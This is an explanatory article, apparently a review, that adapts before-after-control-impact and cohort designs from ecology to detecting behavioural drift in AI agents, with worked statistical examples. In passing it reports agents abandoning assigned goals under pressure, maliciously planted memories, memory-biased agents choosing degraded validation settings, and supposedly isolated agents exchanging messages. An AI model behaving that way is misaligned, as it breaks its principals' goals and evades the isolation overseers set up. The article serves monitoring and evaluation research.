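# Before-after-control-impact designs and cohort studies as tools for detecting drift in AI agents

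## What agent drift is, and what can be mistaken for it

AI agents are software systems that can work for a long time, and they may slowly come to behave differently than they did on their first day. This change is usually called drift. In 2026 researchers studied AI agents using the sort of designs that other fields use to find out whether something has changed over time and why. Ecologists use before-after-control-impact (BACI) designs to judge whether an event, such as the opening of a power plant, has harmed nearby animals. They compare the affected place with a similar, unaffected one, before and after the event. Epidemiologists and demographers use cohort studies, in which they follow a group of people for years or decades and record how they live and who falls ill.

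### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with its instructions, memory and working environment. For instance, an agent that books flights reads a request, calls a search tool, reads the results and then calls a payment tool.

Several parts of such a system can change, in different ways. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. They normally stay the same until a developer trains the model further or replaces it. The instructions are the developer's text stating the agent's role, goal and rules. The stored memory is a collection of records outside the model, such as past solutions, user preferences and reusable workflows. Before each action, the system retrieves a few relevant records from it, as *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The current context is everything the model reads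 at a given moment: the instructions, the retrieved records, the conversation so far and the latest tool results.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model without persistent memory is stateless. Anything outside its context window, the text it can read at once, no longer affects it. Persistent memory removes that limitation, so past interactions can alter the agent's later behaviour. Early systems stored and retrieved records by rules that developers set in advance, whereas many newer ones let the model add, update and delete records. Even a single conversation may leave a stored record. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) measured how often a claim from an agent's first chat later appeared in its user profile, memory or reusable skills.

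Memory also affects an agent's behaviour independently of its instructions. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers transplanted one agent's memory store into another agent that kept its own persona. This moved the recipient's behaviour slightly farther than transplanting the persona alone (p = 0.022), but the researchers concluded that neither part dominates the other.

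### What counts as drift

Agent drift is a lasting change in how an agent behaves in similar situations, caused by its own accumulated history. A single odd answer is not drift, because it does not last. An agent that trades more cautiously during a market crash has not drifted either, because the situation is different. If a provider moves the agent to a new version of the underlying model, its behaviour may change permanently, but this is not drift because the agent's history did not cause the change.

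Under this definition, drift need not be bad. An agent that picks up its user's preferred report format has drifted, and so has one that picks up a habit of skipping safety checks. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how stored facts about a user alter a model's written reasoning, likewise treats adapting to relevant memories as the intended behavior of a system with memory. The problem it documents is that irrelevant memories also shifted the reasoning, by medium to large amounts, in the four models it covered.

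Most recent definitions are narrower and include harm. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), the usual reference for goal drift, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, then sent them news and emails that encouraged them to pursue profit instead. Their score compares the agent's investments under this pressure with those in an undisturbed baseline run. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. All four models they evaluated drifted to some degree, although the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of context.

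*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation, and most of them kept to the goal for 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. But two of them, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, drifted from the goal when they took over a run in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The second result is more informative about drift as defined above, because the takeover gave the models a history of earlier steps.

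Memory drift has several meanings. Pan and colleagues use the term for a misleading or maliciously planted memory that changes what the agent does and how the task ends, which can happen in a single step. Lam and colleagues focus on two slower processes, semantic drift, in which facts become distorted as the agent summarises its own summaries, and procedural drift, in which poor ways of working become entrenched. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is about harmless personal memories that affect professional decisions. In one example, a user's habit of skimming novels leads the agent to choose a "quick" validation setting before it merges a large product catalogue.

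Rath (2026) did much to popularise the broad term "agent drift" in *Agent Drift*, where it means a progressive decline in behaviour, decision quality and coordination over long interactions. Rath reports task success of 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, and the simulation also supplied the correctness labels, so they illustrate how much harm drift could do but are not evidence of how often agents in real use drift.

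Claims of "value drift" usually rest on measured behaviour, meaning what an agent writes or does in a test, although the term sounds like a claim about an inner life. Arike and colleagues say that they make no claims about internal states. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) inferred values from what about 1,200 simulated personas expressed in some 4,000 conversations. More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2% to 7% drifted after repeated conversations. Anyone who had compared only the assigned profile with the final conversation would have reported a great deal of value drift, though nearly all of the mismatch was present before the personas had any history.

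### Four look-alikes

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats a score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer, with a new value on each run. Drift is a change in the agent caused by its own history. Anything else that changes the score can be mistaken for drift.

**Random variation between samples.** A language model picks each word fragment by weighted random choice, so the same agent can do the same task well one day and badly the next. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a single model's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, although the researchers reset the software to an identical state before every run. If the good run had come in January and the bad one in June, the scores would have looked like a steep decline in the agent's performance over time.

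Averaging over many tasks reduces the random variation between runs but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that when six agent configurations were each run ten times on a standard set of programming tasks, the success rate from a single run differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting that should make the model always choose its most probable continuation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because providers process many customers' requests together, on varying hardware, and both affect the computation slightly.

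A careful study measures how much agents' behavior varies when nothing has happened to them. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave a short personality questionnaire twice to clones, copies of an agent with the same model and instructions. Some clones had received no private briefing and talked to nobody in between. Their answers still changed from the first sitting to the second, and that change served as the noise floor for judging the clones that did talk.

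A change in the tasks or the world can be mistaken for drift. In the trading simulation of Arike and colleagues, an agent that buys oil shares in the quarter after its investors complain about poor returns may be responding only to the complaint. A new copy with no trading record might do the same after reading the same email. The baseline runs contained no such emails, so the score under pressure combines the agent's reaction to the messages with any effect of its accumulated record. Better evidence for an effect of history comes from a different experiment, in which agents first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to the original one. The longer the temporary phase, the stronger the drift.

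The reverse also occurs, when the world changes but the agent does not. Suppose a customer raises a spending limit and the shopping agent keeps applying the old one. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for such failures, in which the agent acts on an outdated fact even though the current one is in its context. The agent's results get worse, but the agent itself may not have changed, and a fresh agent might make the same mistake given the same context.

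Many agents run on a model that a provider hosts online and may change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 access points to such models hourly for more than four months. They sent each one a minimal prompt and tracked the probabilities the model gave for the first word fragment of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes. Their test cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or altered hidden instructions, but any of these can look like drift to the agent's owner. Cohort researchers would call this a period effect, a change that affects everyone at the same calendar time.

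Even researchers looking for drift can have trouble separating it from a difference between models. In one supplementary comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the clones that talked and the clones that did not ran on a hosted DeepSeek model under different identifiers. Nobody had recorded the exact versions, so the measured effect of talking may include a difference between two models. Their main result does not have this problem because they served the model for that experiment themselves.

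The software around the model can change as well. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. One change, released on 26 March, introduced a bug that affected any session left idle for more than an hour. For the rest of the session, the software discarded the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. To a user this must have looked like an agent getting worse over a long job. Anthropic reports that at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback and its own tests failed to reproduce the problems.

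A change in the measuring instrument can be mistaken for agent drift. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* used language models to judge whether a failure counted as state drift. Two passes of the judging procedure agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.67 on one data set (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Agreement with a judge from a different model family was much lower, at 0.37. A company that replaced its judge halfway through the year could therefore see its measured drift rate jump or fall with no change in the agents.

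Changing the scoring formula can also change the measured drift. The score used by Arike and colleagues (2025) accumulates over the run, so an early lapse still affects it after the agent has returned to its goal. Menon and colleagues (2026) instead scored the agent's state at each step, so their score can return to zero. Both choices are defensible, but a lower score in the 2026 paper does not by itself show that newer models drift less. The direct evidence for that is that GPT-4o-mini still drifted when Menon and colleagues scored old and new models with the same formula.

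### The question that all the designs serve

The effect of an agent's history on its current behaviour can be estimated by comparing the agent with a copy that lacks the history but is given the same current tasks, hosted model and judge. Any changes in the tasks, model or judge affect both, so they largely cancel out. The remaining difference is the effect of the history plus random variation, and repeated runs average out the random variation. Comparing the agent with its own earlier behaviour doesn't isolate the effect of its history, because the tasks, model and judge may also have changed.

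An agent can sometimes be copied in this way, unlike a lake or a person. Pan and colleagues restore an agent to its recorded state just before an action, neutralise one of its memories, and let the original and altered versions continue under matched conditions. Any systematic difference between them is then caused by that memory. The method requires rerunning the rest of the task for every memory they want to test.

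Dabas and colleagues ran each request five times under each of three conditions: with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflect a trait such as impatience. Agents with biased memories chose degraded settings for 38% to 83% of the critical parameters, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral memories. The researchers had refined their scenarios to provoke as much drift as possible, so these figures are worst cases and don't show how often drift occurs in everyday use. An agent "without its history" can mean one with an empty memory or one with an equally long but uneventful past. Dabas and colleagues used the second as their baseline, because having any memories at all might change an agent's choices.

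Comparing an agent with a copy that has no history does not rule out everything that can be mistaken for drift, either. In early April 2026, a fresh Claude Code session would have outperformed one that had sat idle for an hour, but only because a release on 26 March had made idleness harmful. To see that, an investigator would also have needed idle sessions from before that date.

### Why ecologists and cohort researchers met the problem first

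Ecology and cohort research both study things that change slowly, cannot be copied and keep changing for reasons other than the one under investigation. An ecologist who suspects a power plant of killing fish has only one plant and one stretch of water to study. Fish numbers vary from year to year anyway, a run of warm summers may reduce them, and the survey crew may have replaced its nets since the last count. Cohort researchers also could not assign what they wanted to study. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, give the example of smoking. Researchers could not order people to smoke, so the Framingham Heart Study and the Nurses' Health Study recorded people's smoking habits in ordinary life and followed them to see who fell ill. Jiang and Colditz see the same difficulty in agents, since an agent instructed to be curious shows that it follows instructions,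 not necessarily that it is curious. Many working agents are also hard to copy because their histories depend on private users, outside services and a model that somebody else hosts. When an exact copy is unavailable, an investigator needs a substitute, and ecologists looked for one in a second body of water that the plant did not affect.

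## The before-after-control-impact comparison, step by step

A second body of water is most useful if an ecologist starts work before the power plant opens. She can then measure the abundance of a fish species near the plant and at the second site, before and after the opening, which gives her four numbers. Ecologists call the site near the plant the impact site and the other the control site. Many studies collect only one or two of the four numbers, which limits what they can conclude.

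### Six designs and four numbers

Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, sort the common designs by three features:

| Design | Control? | Measurements before the impact? | Impact assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-only | No | No | No |
| Before-after | No | Yes | No |
| Control-impact | Yes | No | No |
| Before-after-control-impact (BACI) | Yes | Yes | No |
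| Randomised control-impact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Randomised BACI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the randomised designs, researchers choose at random which units receive the impact. Randomised control-impact is what medicine calls a randomised controlled trial. The after-only and before-after designs have no randomised form because they have no control group to assign units to. Christie and colleagues found that only 23% of 4,260 studies of conservation measures used BACI or a randomised design, compared with an average of 36% in social science.

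An invented example shows how the designs differ. A company runs two customer-service agents on the same model, with slightly different instructions. Both must follow a rule against revealing one customer's details to another. Neither has memory at first. The company then switches on memory for one and leaves the other, the control, unchanged. Before and after this change, it tests both agents with the same kind of probes, which are fixed test situations where a caller tries to get another customer's details. The table gives the share of probes in which each agent followed the rule.

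| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory agent | 92% | 78% | −14 points |
| Control agent | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Gap (memory minus control) | +2 points | −6 points | −8 points |

A company that had only the 78% score would have an after-only study. If the company requires 90% compliance, that score is reason enough to take the agent out of service. But it is not evidence of drift, because the agent might have scored 78% from its first day.

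The before-after comparison gives −14 points, which is the memory agent's total change over the period from all causes. The control agent lost 6 points without any memory, so something else probably affected both agents, perhaps a model update by the provider or a harder batch of probes. In a before-after study, which has no control agent, those 6 points would be counted as an effect of memory.

The control-impact comparison gives −6 points, the current gap between the two agents. (The control agent also lost 6 points, by coincidence.) This gap would equal the effect of the memory if the agents had started with the same score, but the memory agent started 2 points ahead, so the comparison understates how far it fell relative to the control agent.

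BACI gives −8 points. Had the memory agent kept its 2-point lead, it would have scored 86% after the switch, and it scored 78%. The estimator is the change in the impact-minus-control difference:

BACI estimate = (impact after − control after) − (impact before − control before)

In the example, this is (78 − 84) − (92 − 90) = −8. Subtracting the control's change from the memory agent's change, −14 − (−6), gives the same result. Economists call this quantity the difference-in-differences.

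The −8 points include every effect of switching on the memory. A sudden drop on the first day and a slow decline over six months could produce the same figure, so a company checking for drift also has to look at how the gap changed during the after period.

### From one visit to many pairs

The ecologist R. H. Green recommended a version of this comparison in a 1979 handbook on sampling for environmental biologists. In his "optimal" design, biologists visit the impact area and the control area once before a discharge begins and once after, taking several samples on each visit. They conclude that the discharge had an effect if the difference between the areas has changed by more than the scatter among the samples would explain.

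Stuart Hurlbert objected in 1984 that the true difference between two places changes all the time, with or without a discharge. Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986) agreed in *Environmental Impact Assessment* that Green's design fails, but they identified the error more precisely and thought a better design could avoid it.

They distinguish three quantities: the number of fish biologists estimate from their nets on a given day, the number actually there that day, and the process mean. The process mean is the average course the population would follow if we could rerun history many times with the same seasons and currents but different storms, births and encounters. The effect of a power plant is a change in the process mean. The actual population varies around that mean, and the estimates vary around the actual population.

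Setting several nets on the same day shows how well the catch represents the fish present that day, but not how far that day's population differed from its average course. Green's test left out this second source of error. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues concluded that one visit before and one after are "useless for assessing impact, unless supported by other information".

The same error is easy to make with agents, because probes take little effort to run. If the company gives each agent 100 probes on one day before the switch and 100 on one day after it, the −8-point estimate has a standard error of about 7 points from random variation between probes alone. With 10,000 probes each day, the standard error falls to 0.7 and the result looks decisive, but it is precise only about the difference between those two days. That difference may be temporary, for example if the memory agent had just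 handled a string of unusual cases before the second day and rarely uses their records a week later.

Stewart-Oaten and his co-authors replaced the single visits with many. Biologists sample both sites at the same time, on many dates before start-up and many dates after. For each date, they average the samples at each site and subtract the control average from the impact average. They then test whether the average difference changed at start-up. The effect of a storm that hits both sites on the same date largely cancels out in the subtraction, and whatever remains adds to the scatter between dates, which the test takes into account. Stewart-Oaten and his co-authors introduced the name BACI in their 1986 paper and conceded that it leaves out the important fact that the sampling is simultaneous. *Assessing Effects of Unreplicated Perturbations* (Stewart-Oaten, Bence and Osenberg, 1992) calls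 the design BACIP, with a P for pairs.

Their worked case was a power plant on the open coast, with data from the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station in California. The control site had to be far enough away to escape most of the discharge but close enough to have the same weather.

Suppose that the percentages in the agent example are averages over six weekly sittings before the switch and six after, with both agents tested in the same hour. The gap between them might have run like this, in percentage points:

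| Period | Gap in each of six weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +5, −1, +2, +6, −3, +3 | +2 |
| After | −9, −2, −7, −10, −3, −5 | −6 |

The estimate is again −8, but its margin of error now accounts for variation between weeks. The gaps vary by about 3 points from week to week in each period. Dividing the variance in each period by six, adding the two results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to −4. The interval is only right if successive gaps are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that retains memory from one week to the next.

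This calculation is the Welch version of the t test, which allows the two periods to have different variances. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues (1992) prefer it to the standard t test and to a randomisation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "before" and "after" to see how often chance gives a gap as large as the observed one. Both alternatives can go wrong when the variances differ and one period has more dates than the other. Both conditions are likely with agents, because a memory may make an agent more erratic as well as less compliant, and a company will often have a few weeks of data from before the switch and many months from after it.

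They also advise against stopping at a test of "no effect". A power plant almost certainly has some effect on the fish, so the useful result is the size of that effect, with a margin of error. Likewise, an agent with six months of stored records in memory almost certainly behaves somewhat differently from one without them, and the company needs to know whether it is losing one point of compliance or twelve.

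*Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) shows what can happen when an agent study lacks simultaneous pairs. The researchers compared a system of agents with and without persistent memory in eight pairs of runs, and the version with memory always ran first. Their servers slowed down by a factor of about 3.5 over the several days of the study. The two versions ran at the same speed within each pair, but the coordinating program gave up 20 times in the runs without memory and only once in the runs with it. The researchers could not tell whether the missing memory or the later slot caused this difference. Interleaving the two versions or randomizing their order would have separated these explanations.

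The same paper reports a comparison on multiple-choice exam questions in which memory seemed to raise the score by 37 points. Someone had fixed the code that extracts the chosen letter from the answer, but only for one of the two versions. When both versions used the same code, the gain was 1 point. A control protects a comparison only against changes that affect both sides, so it could not correct for this one.

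Simultaneous pairs leave one rival explanation, as the 1986 paper acknowledges. Something else large and lasting may happen at only one site at about the time the plant starts up. For the company's agents, this could be a new tool that only the memory agent uses, installed in the same week as the memory. No calculation on the twelve gaps would reveal it, so the company would have to check its records of what it changed and when, and judge how much each change could have mattered.

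Hurlbert also objected that nobody had assigned the plant to its site at random. Stewart-Oaten and his co-authors replied that an impact assessment concerns a particular plant at a particular place, so the plant need not represent plants in general. Likewise, a company checking whether its own agent has drifted does not need that agent to represent others, but a laboratory studying whether memory makes agents drift in general needs many agents.

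### Additivity, and why the scale matters

The −8 points are the effect of the memory only if the memory agent would otherwise have kept its 2-point lead. Ecologists call this assumption additivity, because the effects of time and place add up. Economists call it parallel trends. The two agents can differ in quality and change over time, as long as whatever happens to both of them moves both scores by the same amount.

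Whether two agents' compliance changes by "the same amount" depends on the scale. Suppose the control falls from 90% to 80% and the memory agent from 95% to 89.4%. The gap grows from 5 points to 9.4, so on the percentage scale the memory agent has gained 4.4 points on the control, and the company might conclude that the memory protects its customers. Compliance can also be expressed as odds, the number of times the agent follows the rule for each time it breaks it. The control's odds fall from 9 to 4 and the memory agent's from 19 to about 8.4. Both fall to four ninths of their starting value, so the logarithms of the odds fall by the same amount.

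| Scale | Control agent | Memory agent | Apparent effect of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 90 to 80 (−10) | 95 to 89.4 (−5.6) | 4.4 points better |
| Log-odds | 2.20 to 1.39 (−0.81) | 2.94 to 2.13 (−0.81) | None |
| Rule-breaking rate | 10% to 20% (2 times) | 5% to 10.6% (2.12 times) | Slightly worse |

All three rows describe the same data, but they give different answers because each assumes something different about what would have happened without the memory. Trends that are parallel on one scale need not be parallel after a transformation such as the logarithm, which *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (Ding and Li, 2019) calls a well-known limitation of difference-in-differences.

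The choice of scale cannot create or hide an effect if the control did not change or if the two agents had the same score before the impact. In the first case, the memory agent's predicted score stays the same on every scale. In the second, its predicted score equals the control's later score on every scale. The company's original example has both a starting gap and a change in the control, but the gap is small, so the scale makes little difference. The memory agent's predicted score without the memory is about 87% using the log-odds scale and 86% using the percentage scale, so the estimated loss is 9 points with the first and 8 with the second.

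Failing to find the right scale does more damage in a long series. Stewart-Oaten et al. (1992) give the example of a population at the impact site that is always half the size of the control population. The raw difference between the sites is then large in good seasons and small in bad ones. If more of the "before" dates than the "after" dates fall in summer, the average difference changes even if the plant has no effect. Sampling the seasons equally before and after removes this bias, but the extra scatter makes a real effect harder to detect. A long spell of bad weather should cancel out, but on the wrong scale it also changes the differences and makes those from neighbouring dates similar. For agents, batches of easy and hard probes could have the same effect as the seasons.

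The usual remedy is to transform the data before taking differences. If the weather multiplies both populations by the same factor, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition and the gap becomes constant. Analysts can choose the transformation from knowledge of the process or with a statistical procedure, but either way Stewart-Oaten and colleagues want the choice based on data from before the impact, which the plant cannot have affected. For shares such as the rate of rule-following, log-odds are a natural first choice because a percentage has a ceiling, so an agent at 98% cannot rise by 5 points. An agent with a perfect score has infinite odds, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the counts of both successes and failures. Similarly, zero has no logarithm, so ecologists who take logarithms add 1 to their counts to handle empty nets.

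The analyst can then check whether the transformation worked by plotting the difference between the two sites against their average for every date before the impact. If the effects are additive, the differences should be about the same on dates when both sites are rich as on dates when both are poor, so a line through the points should be flat. The statistician John Tukey devised a formal test of this in 1949, and with only two sites it amounts to testing whether the slope is zero.

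The 1986 paper applies the additivity test to nine years of counts of a small arthropod near San Onofre, all from before the station started up. The raw counts clearly failed (P < 0.0001), even without the most extreme point. After a log transformation the slope was no longer significant (P = 0.16), although successive differences were still correlated. With only six weekly sittings, a company's test would miss all but gross departures from additivity, so the company should rely more on its reasons for choosing a scale and check whether its conclusion holds on a different one.

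A transformation is the wrong remedy when the gap itself has a trend. Near San Onofre, the difference between the sites in the numbers of a marine worm shrank over 30 months before start-up, on both the raw and the logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, the sites would differ less after start-up even if the plant had no effect. The paper instead recommends testing for a trend and, where there is one, leaving the species out of the analysis. A company should be equally cautious if the gap between its two agents was already closing in the weeks before it switched on the memory.

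If the control site has more fish than the impact site in winter and fewer in summer, no transformation that keeps larger numbers larger can make the gap between the sites constant. The effect of a power plant can also change direction. Cooling water from San Onofre may darken a nearby kelp bed when the current runs south and brighten it when the current runs north, and an average over both would hide both effects. For such cases, the 1992 paper suggests using the control as a predictor. Analysts fit one curve to the data from before the impact and another to the data from after it. Each curve predicts measurements at the impact site from those at the control site and from conditions such as the season or the current. The distance between the curves is the effect, which may differ from one set of conditions to the next.

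### Difference-in-differences or covariance adjustment

Even with a suitable scale, analysts disagree about what to do with the starting gap. Difference-in-differences subtracts all of it. Covariance adjustment subtracts only the part that would have been expected to last. In the notation of Ding and Li, simplified:

difference-in-differences = (gap after) − (gap before)

covariance adjustment = (gap after) − β × (gap before)

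The slope β measures how much of a one-point advantage in the first period an agent without memory keeps, on average, in the second. The analyst estimates it by fitting a line that predicts control agents' later scores from their earlier ones. If a lead lasts completely, β is 1 and covariance adjustment gives the same result as BACI. If leads are pure luck, β is 0 and covariance adjustment gives the same result as a control-impact comparison. In the company's example the estimate is −6 − 2β, so a β of 0.5 gives −7 points, halfway between the control-impact figure of −6 and the BACI figure of −8.

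With difference-in-differences, an analyst assumes that the trends would have been parallel without the memory. With covariance adjustment, she assumes that agents with the same earlier score would have had the same distribution of later scores without the memory, whether or not they received it. This assumption, called ignorability, does not depend on the scale used for the scores, but the straight line that analysts usually fit does.

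Either assumption can be wrong. Suppose the company gives memory to a group of agents because they have just had a bad month, scoring 80% against 90% for the rest. Part of a bad month is usually bad luck, so these agents would have recovered somewhat anyway. If β is 0.5 and the other agents stay at 90%, the group's expected score without memory is 85%. If the group does score 85%, difference-in-differences gives a 5-point gain from memory, while covariance adjustment correctly gives zero. But suppose instead that the memory goes to agents in a department whose scores are lower because its customers are permanently harder. The whole gap would then last, and an analyst who subtracts only half of it will wrongly find that the memory did harm.

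Ding and Li show that the two estimates bracket the true effect when either assumption holds, provided that β is below 1. Earlier work had proved this for linear models, and Ding and Li extend it to outcomes of any kind, including yes-or-no results. In the company's example, if the trends are parallel, the true effect is −8 and covariance adjustment understates the loss. If ignorability holds, the true effect is −7 and difference-in-differences overstates it. The distance between the estimates is (1 − β) times the starting gap, so they differ little when that gap is 2 points and can differ a lot when it is 20. When neither assumption holds, the true effect may lie outside the bracket, and the data cannot show whether either one holds.

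A company with two agents cannot use covariance adjustment in this form, because it cannot fit a line to a single control agent. It can only use the control's scores on different dates as a predictor, as the 1992 paper proposes. When researchers have many clones of one agent, the clones have the same expected score before the impact, so covariance adjustment and difference-in-differences estimate the same quantity. Difference-in-differences may still be a little noisier, because it subtracts all of the random variation in the earlier scores.

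### Agent studies that come close

No study of AI agents published by November 2026 appears to use the name BACI, but several use part of the design.

Some studies are control-impact comparisons, such as the one that Dabas and colleagues made between biased and neutral memories. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) compares the news sources that six models cite without memory, with a placebo memory and with memories of a user's preferences. A remembered preference for a left-leaning outlet made that outlet 33 points more likely to appear among the first three citations, and a preference for a right-leaning outlet made it 39 points more likely. The placebo had no detectable effect. Neither study has a period before the impact, but neither needs one to remove a starting gap, because the same model runs with and without the memory. Both studies measure the effect of memories that the researchers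 supplied, not of records that an agent builds up itself over months.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to the full design. Their clones took a personality questionnaire twice. In between, some clones talked for 30 rounds, while control clones with the same private briefings did not talk. The researchers describe their scores as difference-in-differences statistics, and copying the agents serves the same purpose as random assignment. The conversations increased the change in answers by about 0.9 in each of two scenarios, or 0.18 points per personality trait.

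This figure is not quite a BACI estimate, because the researchers dropped the plus and minus signs before averaging. If one clone becomes more extraverted by a point and another less so by a point, the BACI estimate for extraversion is zero, while the score of Zheng and colleagues is 1 for each clone. Their score therefore detects clones that change in opposite directions, which a signed average would miss. It also counts random variation as change, and subtracting the control removes this noise only if both groups are equally noisy. In one scenario, clones that had only read a briefing changed less than clones that had received nothing. This difference is based on eight runs and may be due to chance, but it could also mean that a briefing makes the answers more consistent.

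Zheng and colleagues dealt with the noise by repeating the questionnaire at temperature 0. The silent clones gave the same answers both times, so their change was zero, while the clones that had talked still changed by 1.2 in one scenario and 1.1 in the other. They also report signed changes for each trait, which are BACI estimates in the strict sense. At temperature 0, clones that had discussed community grants moved towards extraversion and neuroticism, and those that had discussed a workforce budget moved away from agreeableness and openness.

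The experimenters took one measurement before and one after, as in Green's design, but avoided its flaw by repeating the whole process. The scenarios had eight runs with conversation and five without, each from the same starting state. Stewart-Oaten and his co-authors defined the process mean in terms of such reruns, which they could only imagine. A company whose agent has spent a year with real customers can't rerun that year either, so it would need the long series of simultaneous pairs of measurements that the ecologists designed.

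## Control agents: shared conditions without shared exposure

Each of those pairs needs a control agent, and what the comparison means depends on which control is chosen. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues wanted a control site near enough to the power plant to share its weather but far enough away to escape its discharge. Apart from additivity, they required only that large, lasting disturbances reach both sites about equally, so the control site did not have to look like the one near the plant.

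### Near and far for agents

An ecologist has to compromise, because moving the control away from the discharge also moves it away from the shared weather. With agents the two requirements come apart. A company can run two agents on the same model and the same servers, in the same hour, and still keep one agent's memory out of the other's reach. The company from the earlier example, which switched on memory for one customer-service agent and not for another, could sort the features of its agents like this:

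| Feature | Should the control share it? | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and host | Yes | An update that reaches only one agent looks like an effect of the memory |
| Dates and hours | Yes | A busy season or a slow server affects one score and not the other |
| Tools and surrounding software | Yes | A bug in one agent's software looks like drift |
| Stream of incoming tasks | Yes | The agent with harder customers seems to be the worse agent |
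| Memory store | No | The control retrieves records that the memory agent wrote |
| Messages | No | The memory agent passes on its habits in conversation |
| Files | No | The control copies from the memory agent's notes |
| Users' reactions | No | Customers treat the control as if it had the memory too |

The shared rows of the table make the comparison more precise as well as fairer. In the model of Stewart-Oaten and colleagues, random events push each site away from its process mean with variance A², and the events at the two sites have correlation r. The variance of the gap on any one date is then

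sampling variance + 2A²(1 − r)

Suppose random events move each agent's compliance by 4 points on average (A = 4) and the gap between the two agents has a sampling variance of 4. If the agents share no conditions, r is 0 and the standard deviation of the gap is 6 points. If they share most of their conditions and r is 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 2.7 points, and the company can detect a much smaller effect with the same number of sittings.

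Stewart-Oaten and colleagues sort disturbances by size, reach and duration, and only those that are large, long-lasting and confined to one of the two sites do serious damage. El Niño is large and long-lasting, but it reaches both sites. A fishing boat may empty one site, but new fish soon arrive from the surrounding water. For the company, a model update is like El Niño, and one abusive customer is like the fishing boat. The dangerous case is something like a reorganisation that permanently sends all refund disputes to one of the agents. If the company knows about such a difference, it can include it in the analysis. The 1986 paper suggests doing this for a control site near the mouth of a creek, with the volume of water in the creek as a predictor.

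The task stream is the hardest condition in the table to match, because a live customer talks to only one agent. The company can assign each new customer to an agent at random, so that both agents get the same mix on average. It should not equalise what happens afterwards, because later differences can be part of the memory's effect. For example, if returning customers confide more in an agent that remembers them, that agent will hold more private details it could reveal. Probes are easier to match because both agents can receive the same ones.

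### Contamination

Contamination means that some of the impact reaches the control, which usually makes the effect look smaller than it is. In the company's example, the memory agent lost 14 points of compliance and the control lost 6, which gave a BACI estimate of −8. Suppose the control lost 3 of its 6 points because it read careless notes that the memory agent left in a shared folder. Without contamination, the control would have lost only 3 points, so the true effect of the memory is −11.

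Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. If the company measures compliance in real conversations instead of probes, callers who want other people's data may discover that the memory agent is easier to exploit and stop trying the control. The control's record then improves because of the other agent's memory, and the gap between the two agents grows by more than the memory agent's own change.

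Separate accounts or containers do not guarantee that a control agent is unexposed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. A company therefore has to check both its control agents' settings and the logs of what they read and received.

It is sometimes unclear in advance how far an impact will spread. Underwood (1996), in *Environmental Design and Analysis in Marine Environmental Sampling*, gives the example of dredging for an airport runway in a coastal bay. The engineers expect any harm to stay close to the dredger, so they choose control sites elsewhere in the bay. But the dredging may stir up contaminants bound to very fine sediment, which can wash over the whole bay. Invertebrates then decline at every site, so the comparison shows no impact. Underwood's remedy is to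 add control sites in other bays. A local impact will make the dredged site differ from the other sites in its bay, while a bay-wide impact will make the whole bay differ from the other bays.

The company could do the same with two groups of control agents. One group works in the same office as the memory agent, with the same shared folders and customers. The other serves a different region and shares only the model and software with the memory agent. If the nearby controls get worse after the switch and the distant ones do not, contamination is a likely explanation, although some other event in that office could produce the same pattern.

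### One impact agent and several controls

Underwood also thought that a single control is not enough, however often biologists sample it. Undisturbed populations in two places often diverge or converge for reasons unrelated to people, so a change in the gap between a disturbed site and its control may reflect only this natural variation. Several controls show how far undisturbed sites usually diverge in the same period.

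Underwood's design is called asymmetrical because it compares one impact site with several controls. Biologists choose the controls at random from places with similar features. The controls may differ from one another and change in different ways. The disturbed site counts as impacted if its change differs from the controls' changes by more than those changes differ from one another.

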